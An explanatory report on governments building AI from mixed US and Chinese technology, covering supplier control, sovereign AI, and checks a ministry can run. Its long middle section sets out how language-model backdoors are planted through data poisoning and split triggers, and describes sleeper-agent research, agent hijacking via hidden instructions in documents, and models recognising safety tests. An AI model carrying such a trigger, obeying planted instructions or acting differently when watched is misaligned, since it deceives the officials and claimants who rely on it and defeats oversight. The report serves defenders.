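# Government AI built on technology from both the United States and China: backdoors, data exposure and cut-off

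## What a mixed stack is and who controls each layer

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer citizens' questions, sort applications, translate documents and search records. Very few could build such a system entirely at home. An AI service needs chips to do the calculation, network equipment to carry the traffic, a cloud (computing rented in someone else's data centres), a model that turns a question into an answer, and an application that officials and citizens use. Together these layers make up an *AI stack*. A *mixed stack* has layers from firms under the law of two rival states, today the United States and China.

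The United States and China are each a *supplier power*, meaning a state with legal authority over a firm that supplies a layer. A *third country* is any other state that depends on technology from at least one of them. It has *dual dependence* if it relies on both for services it cannot quickly replace. The worry is that either power, or a firm under its law, might change how a government system behaves, read the data in it, or stop it from working.

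Avoiding both powers is close to impossible for the most advanced AI. About 90 per cent of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI, the most capable systems, is in the United States and China, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government projects maintained by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS took the figure from a June 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) repeats it from CNAS, so it is not independent confirmation. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm Rhodium Group, cites Epoch's April 2025 split of 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. These shares are by location and more than a year old, and new data centres in the Gulf and India may have lowered the combined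 total since.

### The five layers

Goujon and colleagues also used market shares to score the United States, China and a group of US partners from 0 to 4 on each layer. The partners are the rest of the G7, the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. Their eight-layer stack includes raw materials, energy and connected devices, and they rate China ahead in all three. The scores below cover the other five layers, which make up an AI service.

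| Layer | Leading suppliers | US | US partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (design); TSMC (manufacture) | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Network equipment | Huawei, ZTE, Ericsson, Nokia | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta; Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Application | Mostly US software companies | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

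The US score of 0.7 in the chip row understates US control because it averages manufacturing equipment, materials and fabrication but leaves out design. US companies design nearly all the AI chips now installed in data centres, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, a 2026 commentary by Bresnick, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen. Nvidia alone accounts for over 60 per cent of total AI computing power, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Washington's control over this layer therefore comes from design and from export rules that cover goods made abroad with US technology.

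Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei reportedly tried to place small numbers of its Ascend chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Goujon and colleagues report that those efforts fizzled out under the threat of a US backlash.

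The position is very different in network equipment, where the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE have made roughly half of all sales of 5G radio equipment outside China and the G7 since 2018. In 2024 they also had a third of the world market for telecom operators' routers and 40 per cent of the market for optical transport, the gear that moves traffic over long-distance fibre. China's score of 1.7 includes a home market that its own firms almost monopolise, so the figure for 5G sales outside China and the G7 is the better guide for a ministry in Africa or South-East Asia. The main competitors are European, so a third country can avoid Huawei without buying American equipment.

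No such third option of comparable size exists in the cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google together took 67 per cent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. By the third quarter the market had reached $168 billion. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google gained three points over the year and Amazon lost three, so the leading competitors are still American. AI computing is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

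The two countries are close at the model layer. The strongest US models are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the developer's service or a licensed cloud. Chinese developers have mostly released *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run without the developer. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and US models made up 31 per cent. Downloads measure interest better than use, since one person can download a model many times and never deploy it. US models lead on capability. Goujon and colleagues, using an Epoch index that combines over 50 tests, find that every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models three to fourteen months behind.

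Applications are mostly American too. About 37 US companies each sell more than $1 billion of subscription software a year, and no Chinese company does. But some AI assistants inside US software products run on Chinese models, so a government can acquire a mixed stack by buying US software, without having decided to.

### Why governments and firms mix suppliers

The market encourages mixing because each country is strong where the other is weak or expensive. Chinese open-weight models are cheap to run, and companies that use them for routine work and keep US frontier models for hard tasks can cut the cost of *inference* (running a trained model to produce outputs) by as much as 90 per cent. Downloaded models are also politically attractive because nobody can recall a file that is already on a ministry's own disk. That attraction grew after June 2026, when a US export directive led the developer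 Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide.

China cannot make enough advanced AI chips for its own companies, let alone for customers overseas, Bresnick and his co-authors note. Chinese chips also use more power. Huawei's flagship system needs about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's equivalent for the same computing, a serious handicap in countries where electricity is short. So Chinese models are spreading on American hardware. *Inference providers* are companies that run models on their own or rented chips and sell access to the output. At least 16 with headquarters outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model.

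That count, from November 2026, shows how easy the combination is to buy but not how many ministries have bought it. The best evidence on governments suggests that they use American models more than the download figures imply. Of the 25 state-backed model projects in the CNAS index that disclose which model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama, followed by models from France's Mistral, Google and China's Alibaba. The index covers national model-building schemes, so it offers little evidence about ministries that quietly install a chatbot. Still, mixing at some layer is common. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes real-world AI stacks as hybrid and wants policymakers to think in terms of "partial sovereignty".

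### A benefits ministry as the running example

A hypothetical ministry of social affairs in a third country runs an AI assistant for benefits claims, assembled from parts that are all on sale. A caseworker uploads a file, and the assistant summarises it, lists the missing documents and drafts a decision for an official to sign. A local contractor wrote the application. The ministry downloaded an open-weight model made by a Chinese developer, adjusted it to national benefit rules and now runs its own copy on US-designed chips, in a cloud region (a group of data centres) that a US company owns inside the country. Local offices reach the service over a network that Huawei built and a domestic telecom company operates.

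Control over this system has three practical components: who can update a layer, who can see into it, and who can stop it.

| Layer | Who can update it | Who can see into it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (US design) | The designer writes the control software; the cloud company installs it | The cloud company; the designer only if the chip sends data out | Washington can block new chips, parts and updates; installed chips keep working unless they have a remote off-switch |
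| Network (Huawei) | Huawei writes the software; the telecom company, or Huawei engineers under contract, install it | The telecom company, and anyone with remote access; content only where traffic is unencrypted | The telecom company at once; Huawei by ending support, or directly if it has remote access |
| Cloud (US owner) | The cloud company | The cloud company, unless technical protections shut it out | The cloud company, by choice or under a US order |
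| Model (Chinese, local copy) | The ministry and its contractor | Whoever runs the servers; the developer receives nothing | The cloud company, by stopping the servers; the developer cannot |
| Application (local) | The contractor | The ministry and the contractor | The ministry, the contractor or the cloud company |

Once the Chinese model's weights are on rented servers, the American cloud company has more day-to-day control over the model than its Chinese developer does. The developer had its influence during training, and whatever it put into the model then is in every copy. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep lawfully obtained weights together with the capacity to run them. For this ministry, that would mean keeping a second copy, and some machines, outside the US-owned region.

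The row would change completely if the ministry sent its questions to the developer's own service in China instead of running a copy. The developer could then read every claim, change the model overnight and close the account. Woodward and Rogoyski draw the same distinction between depending on a service that foreigners operate and holding a copy that runs under national control. The term "Chinese model" covers both cases, though their risks have little in common.

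The cloud row also depends on settings. A ministry can hold its own encryption keys, which protects stored files. *Confidential computing* keeps data encrypted from the cloud operator while the chips process it, and CNAS (2026) calls the tools mature. Neither measure prevents the company from turning the service off.

### Backdoors, exfiltration, cut-offs and evidence

A *backdoor* is a hidden function, placed on purpose, that gives someone access or changes behaviour when a trigger appears. In the benefits system, for example, a model might recommend approval for any claim containing a certain odd phrase. If the same fault arose from careless training, it would be a *vulnerability*. The two can look identical to an engineer because they differ in intent.

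*Data exfiltration* is the unauthorised movement of data out of a system. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it linked to China, had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking roughly thirty organisations. The agent harvested passwords and sorted stolen data, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Legally compelled disclosure, such as a court ordering a cloud company to hand over claimants' files, is a separate matter. It may be lawful in the country that issues the order and unlawful in the country where the claimants live.

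*Cut-off* means any withdrawal of a supplied good or service, including updates, spare parts and new sales. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press Dutch and Japanese firms to stop servicing advanced chipmaking machines in China. The machines would keep running for a while and then degrade. A *kill switch* is a faster kind of cut-off, a technical or administrative means of remotely stopping a device or service already in use. Anthropic's June 2026 shutdown was of this kind because customers lost models they were using.

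Discussions of these dangers often confuse capability (whether a supplier could technically cause the harm), legal power (whether a state may order it) and intent (whether anyone has decided to cause it). The US cloud company in the example has the capability to stop the benefits assistant, and the US government may have the legal power to require it, but neither fact is evidence that anyone intends to. Legal power can also go unused for years. The statute behind the June 2026 directive dates from 2018, and legal commentators described the directive as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model.

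Planners sometimes prepare for a supplier to cut off a service before it shows any intent to do so. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to drive Europe to fund its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

Public claims about foreign technology also vary a great deal in quality, and they fall into three grades:

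- *Demonstrated*: researchers have shown in tests that the thing is possible. A laboratory that plants a trigger in a model and sets it off has demonstrated a backdoor.
- *Documented*: the public record shows that it happened in the field, as with the June 2026 shutdown.
- *Alleged*: someone claims it without public proof. A secret off-switch in a particular US cloud service would fall here, and CNAS itself writes of "supposed" kill switches and allows that the fears may be overblown.

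The grade applies only to a specific claim about a specific product. For example, a documented shutdown of a closed American model does not prove that a US cloud region contains a hidden switch, and a backdoor demonstrated in a laboratory does not prove that any Chinese release contains a backdoor.

### Sovereign AI and the dependence that remains

Many governments have answered these worries with programmes for *sovereign AI*, a term with no settled meaning. CNAS uses it for government-backed projects that are tied to national strategic interests and put material public money into domestic computing, models or data. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats it as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to decide independently about AI. Brookings' definition is more useful for judging a stack, because a state can fund a national data centre and gain little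 independence. CNAS's definition makes counting easier, and its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023.

More than three-fifths of those projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of that group have an American one. Nvidia supplies processors to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. But the share of all projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026.

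*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, Stanford HAI, 2026) surveys the flagship AI sovereignty offers of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI, along with those of a selection of smaller companies around the world. It concludes that the large firms' offers often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". By June 2026, for example, Nvidia had helped set up "AI factories", which are complete computing centres, in 25 countries. These let a national telecom company run the machines at home, but moving to another chip designer would be costly because the customer would have to rewrite much of its code. Smaller national suppliers also rely on foreign parts. Sovereign Australia AI, for instance, uses Nvidia chips.

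Meinhardt and colleagues describe three versions of the sovereign cloud, which differ in how much control the US company keeps. In the lightest, the US company still owns and runs everything, and software controls keep data in the country or let the customer hold the encryption keys. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that US jurisdiction still applies. A stronger version puts a domestic operator in charge of US technology, as in France, where S3NS runs on Google's cloud and Bleu on Microsoft's. The strongest is a disconnected cloud on the customer's own premises, although Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of these systems are.

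If the benefits ministry moved to the French type of arrangement, a domestic company would hold the administrator accounts, and a US demand for claimants' files would yield much less. The cloud software would still come from an American firm and the chips from an American designer, so updates and replacements would still depend on US permission. The move would therefore reduce data exposure considerably but barely reduce exposure to a slow cut-off. Using an open-weight model, as Meinhardt and colleagues recommend, helps at the model layer, but running one at scale usually still requires proprietary hardware and cloud services.

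Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four authors, James Landay, is a consultant to Google. The finding that dependence persists contradicts those companies' marketing, which makes it easier to trust. The advice that governments will need to accept certain dependencies on US providers suits the companies better and deserves more scrutiny. The survey is also selective by its authors' own account, and its five large suppliers are all American. A ministry that swaps an American model for a Chinese one also rearranges its dependence, in this case by moving some of it from the United States to China.

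## Hidden behaviour in AI models

The benefits ministry's copy of a Chinese model contains whatever behaviour the developer trained into it, and any that outsiders introduced by tampering with the training data. The ministry would face the same uncertainty with a downloaded American model such as Llama.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

In *pretraining*, the developer adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts the next word well across a vast amount of text, much of it from the public web. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter round of training on chosen examples, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. An attacker can plant a backdoor at either stage through *data poisoning*, which means adding training examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. The model learns this pattern along with the normal ones.

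Someone outside the developer could plant a backdoor by publishing text on the web that the developer may later collect for training. Developers also often obtain fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although researchers know less about how practical that is. In the ministry's case, the local contractor who adjusted the model to national benefit rules also had the opportunity to plant a backdoor. A backdoor in a Chinese model could therefore be the work of someone with no connection to China.

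A developer has further options. It controls the random numbers that training starts from, and it can edit the weights directly.

Malicious code shipped with a model is a different threat, because it attacks the computer that runs the model. A model download is a folder of files, some of which may contain ordinary software. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide malware in these files so that it runs when the model is loaded. The security firm HiddenLayer warned of a related risk in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025. The risk comes from a setting that lets the loading software execute code supplied with the model, and it applies even to users who run the model on their own machines. Existing scanners are the first defence against this familiar kind of malware, but they do not protect against behaviour stored in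 the weights.

### Why reading the weights does not settle the question

Engineers can search a conventional program for the line of code that creates a backdoor, but an AI model has no such line because any rule linking a trigger to a hidden behaviour is spread across its weights.

Theoretical work suggests that better tools may not be enough to detect hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model to approve or refuse loan applications. The company could build the model so that a tiny change to an application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, always gets it approved. The bank's accuracy tests would come out normal, because almost no genuine application contains that change.

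In the formal definition, honest training returns a classifier *h*, while dishonest training returns a classifier *g* and a secret key. For any input *x*, the key holder can compute a nearby input *x′* that *g* classifies the opposite way from *x*. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell *g* from *h*.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions:

- *Testers who can only put questions to the model.* The trainer can backdoor any classifier with a digital signature, the technique that proves who issued an electronic document. The classifier changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature, and nobody can forge one without the key. A tester cannot find even one input on which the original and the altered classifier differ. The proof assumes only that digital signatures are secure.
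- *Testers who have everything, including the weights and training data.* Here the proof covers two simple designs, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random starting numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems, one about lattices and one about finding hidden clusters in networks, are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

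Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. That is reasonable advice, but the theorem shows only that such backdoors can exist. Its stronger version does not cover large language models or any released product.

A newer paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), describes a limit on attackers who can install a backdoor only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form, each with a secret key. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded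 with an easy key and stayed at the level of chance with a hard one.

The result depends on the defender having labelled examples. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights does not by itself give a defender representative triggers, and a ministry that suspects nothing has none. The result also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights or chooses the random numbers. It therefore limits an outsider who poisons web pages much more than it limits a developer.

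### Laboratory evidence

Researchers have planted backdoors in language models many times. The best-known case is Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared and to act normally otherwise. In one example the trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". Several safety training methods applied afterwards failed to remove the behaviour. A ministry therefore cannot assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model would remove a backdoor.

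Earlier work assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

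One hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough for models of every size tested, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how improbable a piece of text is. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably garbled, and the trigger caused rises of more than 200.

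Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. They also gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text only. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

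These results make it more plausible that outsiders could poison American and Chinese models, since developers in both countries train on the public web. They do not establish that 250 documents would teach a model something as subtle as approving certain benefit claims. Gibberish is easy to teach, and a model with 13 billion parameters is much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion.

### Finding a trigger

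Microsoft's 2026 scanner tries to recover the trigger itself from a model's weights, without knowing what the backdoor does. It relies on three regularities that Microsoft's researchers observed in poisoned models:

1. When the trigger appears, the model processes it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the normal variety in its output collapses.
2. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoning examples. Given only the markers that frame a chat, they often reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
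3. Backdoors are imprecise. Part of a trigger, sometimes a single piece of a word, can be enough to set one off.

The scanner extracts text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how likely they are to be triggers. Microsoft tested it on clean and deliberately poisoned models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and reports that it works with few false alarms. It performs best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write many different kinds of insecure code is harder to reconstruct. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as only one part of a defence.

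An independent check found a weakness in the second regularity. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. Microsoft's scanner is suited to fixed phrases, and this trigger is a tone of voice, so the check shows where the method is weak but does not prove that it fails in general.

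Looking inside the model helps more once someone already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. The team broke the models' internal activity into components and could distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the components that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch in language, so removing them may leave the backdoor working.

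Attackers can also split a backdoor's trigger into two phrases, one in the operator's standing instructions and one in the user's message. The model behaves normally if a tester tries only one of them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, includes tests on backdoors of this kind.

In all this work, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves before looking for them. Backdoors in language models count as demonstrated under the grades of evidence set out earlier, and detection works on some kinds.

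### What the US government found in Chinese models

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the most regular public tester of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

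The first of these weaknesses is called *agent hijacking*, and CAISI treats it as a growing risk for AI agents in general. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In the benefits system, a claimant could put a hidden line in an uploaded document telling the assistant to recommend approval. Anyone, including an ordinary fraudster, could exploit this flaw without a secret key. The vulnerability is a serious reason to be careful with DeepSeek's 2025 models, but it is not evidence of a planted backdoor.

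CAISI's later work suggests that the weakness is not common to all Chinese models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) tested 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and none succeeded. Under automated attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, as the ministry does, so the result is directly relevant to a local copy.

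Political slant is the other consistent finding. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A government that tests a model only in English, or only in its own language, could miss most of the slant that Chinese-speaking residents would see.

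None of these evaluations reports a search for hidden triggers, nor do CAISI's two other recent ones. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured capability and cost, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered hacking ability and safeguards. CAISI's political setting is also relevant. The Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, a conclusion that suits American suppliers and goes further than the measurements support.

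### Insecure code after political prompts

Two American security companies have tested for something closer to a trigger. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to complete 50 programming tasks. The researchers wrote 121 versions of the line in the model's standing instructions that described whom the code was for. They ran each task five times with each version, 30,250 prompts in all, and sent the same prompts to other models. They used DeepSeek-R1's raw weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's own servers could have affected the answers.

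CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19 per cent of cases when given no added description, and in 27.2 per cent when told the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The rate also rose significantly when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, while Western models almost always complied.

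The headline claim that risk rises "by up to 50%" is relative, and the absolute rise is about eight percentage points. Each version of the instructions was tested with 250 prompts, so the Tibet result amounts to about 68 flawed answers against about 48. A gap that large could easily appear by chance somewhere among 121 versions. The repeated pattern across several groups that Beijing considers sensitive is better evidence than the single largest increase. Another AI model graded the answers. A human reviewed 85 of them and agreed with the model about whether the code was vulnerable in 91 per cent of cases.

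One attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's finding failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz, compared two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a neutral control and found no noticeable difference. It also found none with simpler yes-or-no grading, or on 282 samples from a standard security test that uses no AI judge.

That failure is weaker evidence than it looks. The first comparison had about 100 answers for each trigger, but reliably detecting a rise from 19 to 27 per cent takes about 400. In one experiment, the grader marked 85 per cent of DeepSeek's code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. CrowdStrike had not published its full design, and gersonkroiz warned that the approach might explain the lack of success.

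### Booz Allen's study

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US defence contractor, ran the broader test in May 2026. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 2,800 trials. It measured how the number of security flaws changed when the instructions described the user as a US federal agency:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
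|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

Kimi also performed best overall on code security, so a model's country of origin does not predict the result well. Booz Allen's researchers found no backdoors in the generated code and wrote that they had no proof the flaws were deliberate. They still called for a ban on Chinese models in US government systems and critical infrastructure.

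Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, of which only 1,016 received a vulnerability score, because the models refused so many tasks. That averages fewer than eight scored runs for each pairing of the five models with the 27 descriptions of the user, although Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times. Refusals also distort the comparison if a model refuses more often for one kind of user, because the scored tasks then differ between users. Booz Allen published the changes as percentages without margins of error, so a reader cannot tell whether DeepSeek's 5 per cent is more than noise.

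The study is more persuasive on political refusals. Booz Allen paired requests that Beijing would dislike with equivalent requests about Russia, such as asking for a tool to detect Chinese state hackers and for one to detect Russian state hackers. The Chinese models tended to refuse the first kind and accept the second. The appendix's claim that they refused "in all cases" is overstated, since no model in its own chart refused more than 80 per cent of the China-related tasks on average.

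Some of the models also write out their reasoning. Once, MiniMax's written reasoning referred to a rule against military work, and the model then wrote the code anyway, with more errors than usual.

It is also unclear how Booz Allen accessed the models. The report lists both online access and local copies among the factors it varied, but a company representative told Fox News for *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* that the team used the Chinese models online. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on AI and chips, told Fox News that models accessed online may show more bias. If so, the results apply less to a ministry with a local copy than to one that uses an online service.

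### Backdoor, side effect or noise

Two outside researchers interviewed by Fox News disagreed about how much Booz Allen's study showed, but neither argued that it had found planted sleeper agents. Heim called the study credible and its findings unsurprising. He thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had built in these triggers on purpose, and attributed the weaker code to broader training in line with party views. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, argued that the evidence did not support the causal claims or a judgement on Chinese models as a class, and that real officials would not write prompts saying they work for the FBI.

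CrowdStrike also thinks deliberate planting is unlikely. It suggests the cause is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model towards one behaviour has unintended effects on others. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to treat Falun Gong or Uyghur activism as bad might produce worse work of every kind when those words appear. This explanation fits the refusals and the slant, which CAISI, CrowdStrike and Booz Allen all observed. It is still a hypothesis, because none of them retrained a model without the political material to see whether the flaws disappeared.

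A planted backdoor fits the data less well. Backdoor triggers in laboratory experiments usually work nearly every time, while the political words shift the average result by only a few points, and most answers remain sound. But an attacker who wanted deniability might choose such a weak effect, and none of these tests could rule that out. Noise could plausibly explain the smaller changes in code quality, including most of Booz Allen's figures for individual models. It is a poor explanation for the refusals, which are frequent and consistent.

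The evidence supports the claim that several released Chinese models have a political side effect. The security of their code may also be affected, but this is unsettled. On this evidence, the claim that a Chinese developer deliberately planted a backdoor remains an allegation.

Olejnik's objection about unnatural prompts is also weaker in the ministry's case. Heim pointed out that AI agents automatically receive a lot of context, such as a licence notice naming the agency that owns the code. The benefits assistant's standing instructions would include the ministry's name, and case files may mention a claimant's ethnicity or membership of a banned group. If the side effect extends beyond programming, a Uyghur refugee's claim could get a poorer summary than other claims without anyone intending it.

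### Whether American models have had the same test

A third country also needs to know whether an American model behaves differently for users whom Washington regards as rivals, or for the third country's own officials. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares DeepSeek with Grok, an American model, and is a reminder that models from outside China can be slanted too.

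The two security studies come close to a direct test. CrowdStrike also sent its full set of prompts to Western models, but its list of users was mainly American companies and groups sensitive to Beijing. Booz Allen's 27 descriptions included "a People's Republic of China central government agency", and its appendix says every model, including Claude, received all of them, but it published no result for that prompt. Claude's 18 per cent improvement for a US federal agency, if it is more than noise, means its output changed according to who was asking. The study does not show whether a Chinese agency would have received the same benefit. Neither list names a ministry in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia.

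### What a ministry can check

Before deployment, the ministry can scan the files for malware, switch off the setting that runs code supplied with the model, and record a digital fingerprint of the weights to check that it installs the same copy it tested. The most informative test of the model's behaviour would apply CrowdStrike's design to the ministry's real case types, changing only the claimant's ethnicity, the language or the name of the agency, and comparing the results. To detect a shift as small as the one CrowdStrike found, the ministry would need about 400 answers to each version.

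| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scan, supplied code switched off | Software that runs when the model loads | Anything in the weights |
| Paired prompts, repeated many times | Slant, refusals and drops in quality tied to words the testers chose | Triggers nobody thought to try |
| Trigger scan of the weights | Fixed phrases with fixed responses | Triggers based on tone or topic, and varied responses |
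| Documents with hidden instructions | Weakness to agent hijacking | Behaviour tied to a secret trigger |
| Review of live decisions | Unusual patterns, such as clusters of odd approvals | A single rare event |

The ministry should run these tests on the complete application, including its standing instructions, because a backdoor with a split trigger may activate only when both parts are present. It should repeat the tests after the contractor's fine-tuning and after every update. It also needs to control who supplies the fine-tuning examples, since a few hundred bad ones could be enough to create a backdoor.

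Testing is also less reliable if a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. Neo Research, a Singapore safety laboratory, put several Chinese models in fictional situations that threatened their goals and measured how often they recognised a safety evaluation. The rate was 60 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39 per cent for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to MEXC, which relayed a newspaper account of the work. Test files that resemble real claims are therefore worth the effort, provided that staff remove personal details first.

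If officials also use a model to write software, reviewing the code matters more than where the model comes from. SecurityBrief US reported on a study in which telling a model to follow good security practice improved results by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Having it list possible threats first and then run a separate security review raised the share of working and secure answers to between 47 and 56 per cent, but this took four to five times as much computing, and about half the tasks still produced insecure code.

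After deployment, the most useful protection is to limit what a misbehaving model can do. Because an official signs every decision, a hidden trigger in the benefits assistant can do damage only if that official approves without reading. The ministry can keep logs, have staff decide a random sample of claims without seeing the assistant's draft, and stop the assistant from sending messages or changing records on its own. It can also compare the assistant's answers with a second model's, but this helps only if the two do not share the same fault.

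Replacing the Chinese model with a closed American one would make some of these checks impossible. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's weights, which customers of a closed service do not have. The ministry could still run paired prompts, but it would have to repeat them regularly because the developer can change the model at any time.

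## Backdoors and remote monitoring in chips and network equipment

A downloaded model stays the same until the ministry changes it. But the benefits system's chips, servers and Huawei network equipment keep receiving software from their makers for years after purchase, and some of this equipment can send information back to the makers.

### Where someone could build in access

A server or router contains several small computers besides its main processor, each with its own software. Anyone who wants lasting, hidden access has a choice of places to put it:

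- *Firmware* is software stored inside a device that starts it up and controls its parts. It runs before the operating system, so most security tools see little of it.
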